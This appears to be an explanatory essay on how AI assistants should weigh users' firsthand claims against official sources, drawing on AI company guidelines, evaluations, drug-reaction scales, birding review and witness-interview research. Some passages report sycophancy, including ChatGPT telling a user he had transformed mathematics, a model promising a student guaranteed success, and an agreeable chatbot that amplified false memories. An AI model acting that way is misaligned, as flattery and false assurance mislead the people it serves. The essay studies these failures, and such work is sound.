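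The constitution says Claude's confidence should match the evidence and reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It also says that Claude may disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and that doing so can take courage. This goes further than OpenAI's advice to use reliable sources. In June 1986, a model following the constitution could have told a Cumbrian farmer that the ministry's three-week forecast assumed clay soil and might not hold on peat. A model following OpenAI's text could have reached a similar answer by expressing uncertainty, but with less explicit permission to doubt the ministry.

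The obvious danger is that a model will think it is braver and better informed than the experts. For three weeks, ChatGPT departed from the consensus by telling Allan Brooks that he had transformed mathematics. A model that takes calibration seriously should avoid this, because calibration rules out overconfidence in unorthodox claims as well as official ones. But a badly calibrated model can't easily tell that it is badly calibrated, so this safeguard depends on the model already being well calibrated.

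Askell and colleagues also want Claude to protect people's independence of thought by offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views, and respecting people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. This resembles OpenAI's 2024 rule, but it still allows Claude to tell someone plainly that they are wrong, as long as it gives reasons they can check. The constitution also recognizes a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", so the hiker may decide to take the syrup herself, but the decision about whether her father sees a doctor is not hers alone.

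### "I am a nurse and the leaflet is wrong"

Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Claude can answer other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer. Askell and colleagues designed the method for deciding whether to help with risky requests, but it also works for claims a model can't check.

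A user might write, "I am a nurse and the leaflet is wrong. It says this syrup tastes of strawberry, but every child on my ward says banana. Can you help me write a note for parents?" Some people who send this will be nurses, some will be parents claiming to be nurses, and a few will be joking. Claude should write the note for all of them without asking for proof, because the worst likely result is that a child expects the wrong flavor.

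In an example with invented numbers, a thousand people send Claude this message: "I am a nurse and the leaflet is wrong. It says four tablets a day at most, but eight is fine. Can you write out a schedule?" Nine hundred are nurses who have seen doctors safely prescribe eight tablets to patients on their wards. The other hundred include nurses who are thinking of a weaker tablet, patients in severe pain at home, and a few people who want to hurt themselves. If Claude confirms the dose and writes the schedule, it saves each of the nine hundred about ten minutes, or 150 hours in all. If one in ten of the others is seriously harmed as a result, that is ten people. Even if 990 of the senders were nurses of the first kind, Claude would save them 165 hours and, at the same rate, one other person would be seriously harmed.

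Claude should therefore not confirm the dose, although it has good reason to think the sender is probably telling the truth. It doesn't need to accuse her of lying or refuse to discuss the subject. It can say that doctors sometimes prescribe more than a leaflet allows when they can monitor the patient, so her account may be true. It can also suggest that she check the prescription with the hospital pharmacist, and say that nobody at home should exceed the limit unless their own prescriber has told them to. That answer is useful to the nine hundred and much safer for the hundred. A bare refusal would be worse for nearly everyone, and Askell and colleagues warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

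The answer changes if the nurse thinks the leaflet's dose is too *high* because two of her patients collapsed after taking it. Most people who send that message will be worried about someone, and hardly anyone could be hurt by advice to call a pharmacist or doctor before the next dose. Claude should give that advice at once, even if it thinks the leaflet is probably right. It shouldn't tell her to stop the drug without consulting one of them, since missing a dose can also be dangerous. Her credential is equally hard to verify in both cases, but acting on a false claim is much less dangerous in this one.

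A message that gives the tablet's strength, the patient's kidney function and the wording of the prescription is more likely to come from a real nurse than one without those details. The constitution suggests that Claude might give more latitude on maximum doses where there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as one. But such details become weaker evidence the more an assistant relies on them, because if certain details reliably produced the dangerous answer, people would share them online and many more impostors would soon use them.

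The method can be unfair to an honest expert, who gets a more cautious answer because of what other senders might do. It also depends on guesses about who those senders are, and a model that overestimates how many are lying will be too suspicious of ordinary users. The numbers in the example are invented, and so are any that Claude uses, because it can't tell from the message what share of senders are nurses.

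### Whether the models follow the rules

OpenAI tested its own models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, March 2026). GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

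These scores suggest real progress, but they are weak evidence of how models handle firsthand claims. Each point was tested with fewer than three conversations on average, and the published results include no separate figure for factual claims by users. The grader was also the highest-scoring model, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. Their test conversations were also simple, everyday ones without tricks or pressure.

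*SpecEval* (2025) includes a more pointed prompt, written to test the Spec's rule that assistants should be rationally optimistic. A user who keeps failing asks for a message guaranteeing that they will succeed in next week's finals as long as they stay hopeful. In the sample reply, the model promises that success is "bound to come your way". A request for encouragement can thus lead a model to state something it has no reason to believe, though one reply can't show how common this is.

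The Pander Score of Botas and colleagues is closer to a test of the sycophancy rule, because it measures how far a user's apparent opinion shifts an answer. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol imply that if it would otherwise have said 50%, a user who is 90% sure would move it to about 54% in conversation and 60% when it is writing something for the user. So it nearly followed the rule in conversation, but not in writing tasks.

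Anthropic publishes no comparable percentage in the constitution. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behavior might not always match the document, and promise to report departures in the system cards for new models. OpenAI likewise acknowledged, when it released the October 2026 edition of its model guidelines, that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, and said it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude Fable 5's Pander Score was almost perfect in conversation, but about as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol's in tasks.

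### One judgment, repeated to everyone

A doctor who wrongly rejects the consensus can harm her own patients, but an assistant that does so can give the same wrong answer to millions of people. Askell and colleagues point out that because all copies of a model have the same weights, the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Suppose each of a thousand doctors has an independent 5% chance of being wrong about a drug. About fifty will be wrong, and a patient who asks a second doctor has a good chance of discovering the mistake. If all thousand rely on one model with a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is the same, but the doctors will be either all right or all wrong. A second doctor will then repeat the first one's answer, and her agreement adds no more evidence than that of the followers of Goldman's guru.

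That is a good reason for an assistant to be slow to replace the consensus with its own opinion, and it helps explain why both companies want their models to leave people room to disagree. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Spec. Such a survey can make the rules more legitimate, but it can't show that they lead to true answers.

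However, an assistant that always repeats the consensus also makes the same mistake everywhere. In early 2021, it could have told every woman who asked that there was no evidence that the vaccines affected periods, without mentioning that trial staff hadn't asked participants about them. It might also have discouraged some women from reporting what they noticed, and reports like these led researchers to study the question. The company can at least correct a single assistant's mistakes all at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

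The argument from scale is much weaker for most firsthand claims, because the assistant isn't replacing the consensus for everybody. If it tells the hiker to plan as if the footbridge were out, it still tells people who haven't reported anything that the park lists it as open. It applies a policy of taking such reports seriously across millions of conversations, and that policy can be right even though some of the reports are wrong. But the assistant has to be selective about which reports it believes. Believing everyone who has seen a missing bridge will save some people a dangerous walk. If the assistant also believes everyone who credits a syrup for their recovery, it will endorse the same useless remedy every flu season.

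## Methods for drawing out and grading a user's evidence

Like doctors, bird recorders and police officers, an AI assistant has to decide whether to believe strangers' firsthand reports, sometimes unlikely ones, of things it didn't see. Each of these professions has developed ways of questioning witnesses and grading their answers, but researchers have tried only some of these methods with AI.

### Ten questions about a side effect

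Doctors often disagree about whether a drug caused a patient's complaint. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues had two doctors and four pharmacists sort 63 published cases into definite, probable, possible and doubtful reactions (*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, 1981). Any two of them agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases. Six weeks later, the same six people judged the same cases using a ten-question scale, and agreement rose to 83–92%.

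Doctors still use the Naranjo scale widely. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and liver injury, gives the points for each answer ("don't know" always scores 0):

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the symptom appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
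| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse on a higher dose or better on a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient had a similar reaction to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 |
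| 10. Does any objective evidence confirm the symptom? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Much of the evidence scored on the scale is firsthand, such as when the symptom began and whether it went away. Previous reports are worth only one of the 13 possible points, so a reaction that nobody has described before can still count as probable or even definite.

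Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their raters might agree and all be wrong. They had no independent way to find out which reactions a drug had caused, so they could only compare the scores with expert opinion and another scale. "Probable" is therefore a label for a range of scores, and nobody has shown that the drug caused the reaction in more than half of such cases.

The scale also requires information that few patients have. According to LiverTox, the scale was designed for clinical trials, which is why it includes questions about placebos and drug levels. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. The question on alternative causes produced the most disagreement among the original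 raters. LiverTox also cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45% of them.

*Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* points out that the scale judges one drug at a time and ignores interactions between drugs. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury* objects that a reaction can count as "possible" merely because the patient took the drug. Any symptom that starts after the first dose earns two points, which is enough for a "possible" rating even if nothing else is known.

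The points don't always match the strength of the evidence either. Suppose a statin user has muscle pain. The pain is a known reaction (1 point), began after her first tablet (2), faded when she stopped (1) and came back when she restarted (2), so she scores 6. If the pain also comes back on a placebo, as symptoms often did in the SAMSON trial, she loses only one point, and the statin is still rated the "probable" cause. Judged by likelihood ratios, the placebo result should have cancelled most of the support from the other answers.

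### Nightmares after a new drug

In an invented case, a woman starts a new tablet on Monday and has violent nightmares from Thursday on. She stops taking it a week later, and within two nights she is sleeping normally. The leaflet doesn't mention nightmares, and neither does anything else in print. She gets two points because the nightmares began after she took the drug and one because they ended when she stopped, for a total of 3. The score then depends on what else she and her doctor find out:

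| What they find out | Change | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0 | 3 | Possible |
| She had a fever that week | −1 | 2 | Possible |
| Her doctor has ruled out other causes | +2 | 5 | Probable |
| The nightmares returned when she took the drug again | +2 | 5 | Probable |
| They returned, and her doctor has ruled out other causes | +4 | 7 | Probable |
| They did not return when she took the drug again | −1 | 2 | Possible |

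The drug would count as the "definite" cause only if she scored two points more than the best of these results. She would get those points if, for example, published reports had established nightmares as a side effect of the drug and a similar drug had given her nightmares before.

The fever lowers her score by only one point and leaves the rating unchanged. But if it rose and fell on the same days as the nightmares, it would explain them about as well as the tablet does. Published cases often have this problem. *Fluoroquinolones and risk of nightmares* found four case reports of nightmares on this family of antibiotics. All four patients stopped the drug and got relief after a median of 24 hours. Two of them were taking it for *Salmonella typhi*, which causes typhoid fever. *Occurrence of Terrifying Nightmares after Few Days of Mirtazapine Use* describes a woman with severe depression whose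 nightmares stopped soon after she quit mirtazapine, an antidepressant. Her insomnia came back at the same time, so she may have dreamed less because she was sleeping less.

Recurrence is better evidence, because a fever is unlikely to return by chance on the day someone restarts a drug. *Ranitidine-Associated Sleep Disturbance* (Werbel and Cohen, 2018) describes a 40-year-old man who took ranitidine, a drug for stomach acid, to treat a stubborn wart. Within three days he was having bizarre, threatening dreams. They ended promptly when he stopped the drug after three weeks, and returned within a day when he restarted it three weeks later. Werbel and Cohen gave the case a Naranjo score of 8 and considered the cause confirmed.

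They were probably right, but the man knew when he was taking ranitidine, so he may have expected the dreams to return. He had also been prescribed a new wart cream at the same visit, and the report doesn't say whether he stopped and restarted that too.

He restarted the drug on his own and came to no harm, but a second reaction can be worse than the first, and stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. A clinician should decide whether to restart a drug as a test. An assistant can ask whether the user has already restarted one, because the answer is useful evidence, but it shouldn't suggest that they try.

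### Trials with one patient

A single-patient (N-of-1) trial removes the problem of expectation by giving the patient the drug and a placebo in random order, without saying which is which. SAMSON was a set of 60 such trials.

Suppose the woman's doctor arranges five pairs of weeks, each with one week on the drug and one on the placebo. If the drug does nothing, the chance that her nights are worse in the drug week of all five pairs is 1 in 32. If the drug does cause nightmares, and makes the drug week worse nine times in ten, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Five out of five therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 19. Four out of five is five times as likely to happen by luck, and its ratio is only about 2. A short trial can settle a personal causal claim if the effect is large and consistent, but a mixed result may barely change the odds.

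The drug also has to leave the body between periods. After a time *t*, the share that remains is roughly

share left = (1/2)^(*t* / half-life)

*Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression returned when the dose went back up after a two-week break. Semaglutide, a diabetes drug, has a half-life of about a week, so about a quarter of it remained at the end of the break. The case scored 7 on the Naranjo scale, but the report treats the recurrence as supporting evidence, not confirmation.

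Single-patient trials suit symptoms that come and go within days and are safe to bring back. They are useless for a reaction that happens only once and too dangerous for one that might kill. They also need a doctor and someone to make the matching placebos. An assistant can explain the idea and help keep the diary, but it can't run the trial.

### Rare birds and lookalikes

Birdwatchers send their sightings to eBird, a database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. Volunteers who know the local birds set the highest number of each species they would expect at each time of year, and an automatic filter flags any higher count. In Lubbock County, Texas, the filter flags a report of more than 50 horned larks in June, or of even one common raven. The lab tells observers not to remove the bird or lower the count because of a flag, but to look again and add details. A volunteer reviewer weighs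 those details against the rarity of the report.

In Bayesian terms, the filter supplies a rough prior and the details supply the likelihood ratio. eBird advises observers to give at least three features that identify the bird, to write them down on the spot, and to explain how they ruled out similar species. This explanation is often more useful than the description, because a description can fit more than one species. For example, an observer would be just as likely to write "tall dark bird" with a "long down-curved bill" about a white-faced ibis as about a glossy ibis.

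Confidence and familiarity count for much less than a description of what the person observed. In a bird report, "seen well" is not enough, and "have seen this species many times in my backyard" can even be a warning sign, because a traveler who knows a bird from home may assume it is common everywhere and not look closely. The same caution applies to a user who says "I've done this job for twenty years" without describing what happened this time.

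eBird reviewers mark a record as "Accepted" or "Unconfirmed". An unconfirmed sighting stays out of the public data but remains on the observer's own list, which reviewers can't alter. This lets eBird protect its data without declaring that the observer was wrong. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reported that reviewers validated 57% of the records they evaluated. Many of the other 43% may have been real birds with poor descriptions. By then, reviewers had spent more than 190,000 hours on almost 23 million records, or about 30 seconds on each.

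According to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*, reviewers may hold people they know to be reliable to a lower standard for minor rarities, though who qualifies is sometimes disputed. An assistant that remembers past conversations could try something similar, but it seldom finds out whether a user's earlier reports were true, so it would have little to base its trust on.

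### Asking without leading

A witness may know more than they first say. Police forces in many places use the cognitive interview, which psychologists designed to bring out the rest. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* lists its four original memory aids: witnesses report everything, mentally return to the scene, tell the story in a different order, and tell it from another perspective. *It Takes Two* includes a sample script for requesting every little detail, whether or not it seems relevant, with the instruction "but please don't guess."

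The cognitive interview draws out more evidence without making it more reliable. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, pooled 25 years of research and found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. Repeating the interview has a similar effect. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, found that witnesses to a filmed event remembered new details in a second interview. The witnesses also made more errors, but the overall share of correct details did not fall.

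*Police Officers’ Interrogation Expertise and Major Objectives in Police Service and Training* recommends beginning with a free account, moving to open questions, leaving closed questions until the end, and avoiding suggestive ones altogether. An assistant should follow the same order. If a user thinks a tablet caused her nightmares, the assistant can ask, "What was the week like before the nightmares started?" so that she has room to mention a fever, a second drug or a funeral. It should avoid asking, "Did the nightmares start right after the tablet?" because she could tell which answer would help her case.

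Chatbots can do real damage with leading questions. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. They then asked most of them 25 questions, five of which contained something false. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The table gives the share of those five details that people then remembered falsely:

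| How people answered the questions | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with their answers and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers had instructed the last chatbot to agree, so its figure may not be typical. But assistants often agree without instructions, and the leading questions did harm even in a plain survey. If an assistant suggests a detail and the user later repeats it, the assistant may treat its own suggestion as independent evidence, much as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks's results.

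Neutral questions can help draw out what a user remembers. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot that asks witnesses a series of simple questions soon after an event. Some of the ninety participants described the event ten minutes later, either to the chatbot or to a person, while others gave no early account. In a full interview the following week, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. This last group was also slightly less accurate. Part of the benefit probably comes from going over the memory while it is fresh, so writing a note on a phone soon after the event might work nearly as well.

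### Do assistants ask before they answer?

Until recently, AI assistants hardly ever asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the question, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

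Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but also made them even less likely to ask. Searching is the best remedy for outdated knowledge, but an assistant that has just found the park's web page may be less inclined to ask the hiker what she saw. The test used old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer assistants ask more often.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built a test called AskBench from ordinary exam questions. In 400 of its conversations, they removed facts needed for the answer, such as the age and medical history of a patient with chest pain. A second model played the user and revealed a fact only when the assistant asked for it. Before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained all the missing facts in 12.4% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 11.8%.

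The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask for missing facts before answering. It lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking about something irrelevant. It earned 0.8 for a question that covered some of the missing facts and 1 for a question that covered all of them. After training, it got every missing fact in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%.

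In another 400 conversations, the user confidently stated something false. After training on similar cases, the model corrected every false statement in 89.4% of conversations, up from 18.8%. But it asked at least one needless question in 46.3% of them, and its accuracy was 54.8%, far below the 84.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training. Because the user's confident claims were always wrong, the test can't show whether asking questions helps an assistant recognize when a user is right.

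The most realistic trial of these methods comes from medicine. Google's AMIE, a system for medical conversations, keeps lists of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and uses them to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes the patient's account and invites corrections. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE before an appointment, while a doctor watched. Among the 98 who kept the appointment, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one for 90%, and its top choice was right for 56%. Doctors who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the clinic staff's, but found the staff's treatment plans more practical.

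The doctors watching the chats never had to stop one for safety reasons, but one doctor had to correct AMIE when it told a patient that a past operation was still to come. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models, which have also had trouble with the date elsewhere. The patient was the better authority on whether the surgery had happened.

This is good evidence that a model can take a useful medical history from real people. It doesn't show how much the questions or the summary contributed, because every patient got both. The study also excluded mental health complaints, so it provides no evidence about someone like Stein-Erik Soelberg.

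*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared six interviews by clinicians with ten by a language model. Of the model's questions, 41% invited patients to elaborate, compared with 27% of the clinicians'. But the model tended to ask two things at once, which makes a "yes" hard to interpret. It also recorded answers on subjects nobody had raised, and did so 2.5 times as often as the clinicians. All these guesses were that the patient did not have some characteristic, and about 95% were right. Still, "no other medicines" means little in a summary if the assistant never asked about them.

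### When questions make users less careful

Asking questions also changes how people treat the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. One of the assistant's three answers met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one, such as a requirement that the lock be installed within a week.

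People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the part of the decision that a question had covered. Because their answers had shaped the reply, the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of a more personal recommendation, though ordinary users get both together anyway.

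A user who has spent five minutes describing her nightmares may therefore accept whatever the assistant concludes. The danger is greatest when the assistant agrees with her, since she then has no reason of her own to look for a mistake. Questions can also be tiring. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which answering them took users more mental effort, and people presumably have little patience for needless questions like those the AskBench training produced.

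### A procedure for assistants

The methods above can be combined into one procedure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and most of its steps are proposals that work in other fields but that researchers have yet to try in assistants:

| Step | For the woman with nightmares | Tested in assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate what the user observed from what they infer | She observed the nightmares and their dates, and infers that the tablet caused them | Proposal |
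| Ask when, where, how often, and what else changed | How often did she have nightmares before? Did she have a fever, stress or another new drug? | Partly |
| Ask for records or other witnesses | Did she write down the dates? Did her partner notice her waking? | Proposal |
| Check the scope and date of the published finding | Is the leaflet current? Did the drug's trials ask about sleep? | Partly |
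| Consider what to expect if the user is wrong | Would she probably have had a bad week anyway? | Proposal |
| State both the report and the record | Her timing fits the drug, but the leaflet doesn't list nightmares | Partly |
| Suggest a safe test | A sleep diary to show her doctor | Proposal |
| Set caution by the cost of error | She should ask about the drug before changing anything | Proposal |

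The tested parts come from different studies with different aims. AMIE and AskBench show that models can ask for missing facts, but neither measured whether the answers helped a model judge a claim that contradicts the record. In one case, search corrected Gemini 3's mistake about the year. In the experiment with English and German readers, only plain disagreement reliably corrected their beliefs. No study has tested replies that take the user's observation seriously while disagreeing with the conclusion, and such replies may be harder to follow.

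To grade a user's evidence, an assistant mostly needs to ask what it would expect to see if the user were wrong. If the woman has spells of nightmares every month, one could easily have fallen in her first week on the tablet, but coincidence is a poor explanation if she hasn't had a nightmare since childhood. Atwell and colleagues asked models for probabilities of this sort, but only to check whether the models' beliefs were consistent. An assistant could estimate them while deciding what to ask, since the most useful question is usually the one whose answer would differ most depending on whether the user is right.

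After a few questions, the assistant might tell her that the drug is a possible cause, that the fever is another, and that the absence of nightmares from the leaflet means little if nobody in the trials asked about dreams. It should say which points rest on her memory and which on something it looked up, so she can check both. It can suggest that she write down the dates now and take them to her doctor or pharmacist, and that she report the suspected reaction to the medicines regulator, which doesn't require proof. If the nightmares come with thoughts of suicide, the assistant should skip the remaining questions and help her get urgent care.

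Most conversations need far fewer steps. A question is worth asking only if some plausible answer would change the advice. The assistant should recommend the road to the hiker even if it has doubts about her report, so it hardly matters how far away she stood or whether anyone was with her. With an hour of daylight left, the assistant should ask only whether she is sure it was the same bridge.
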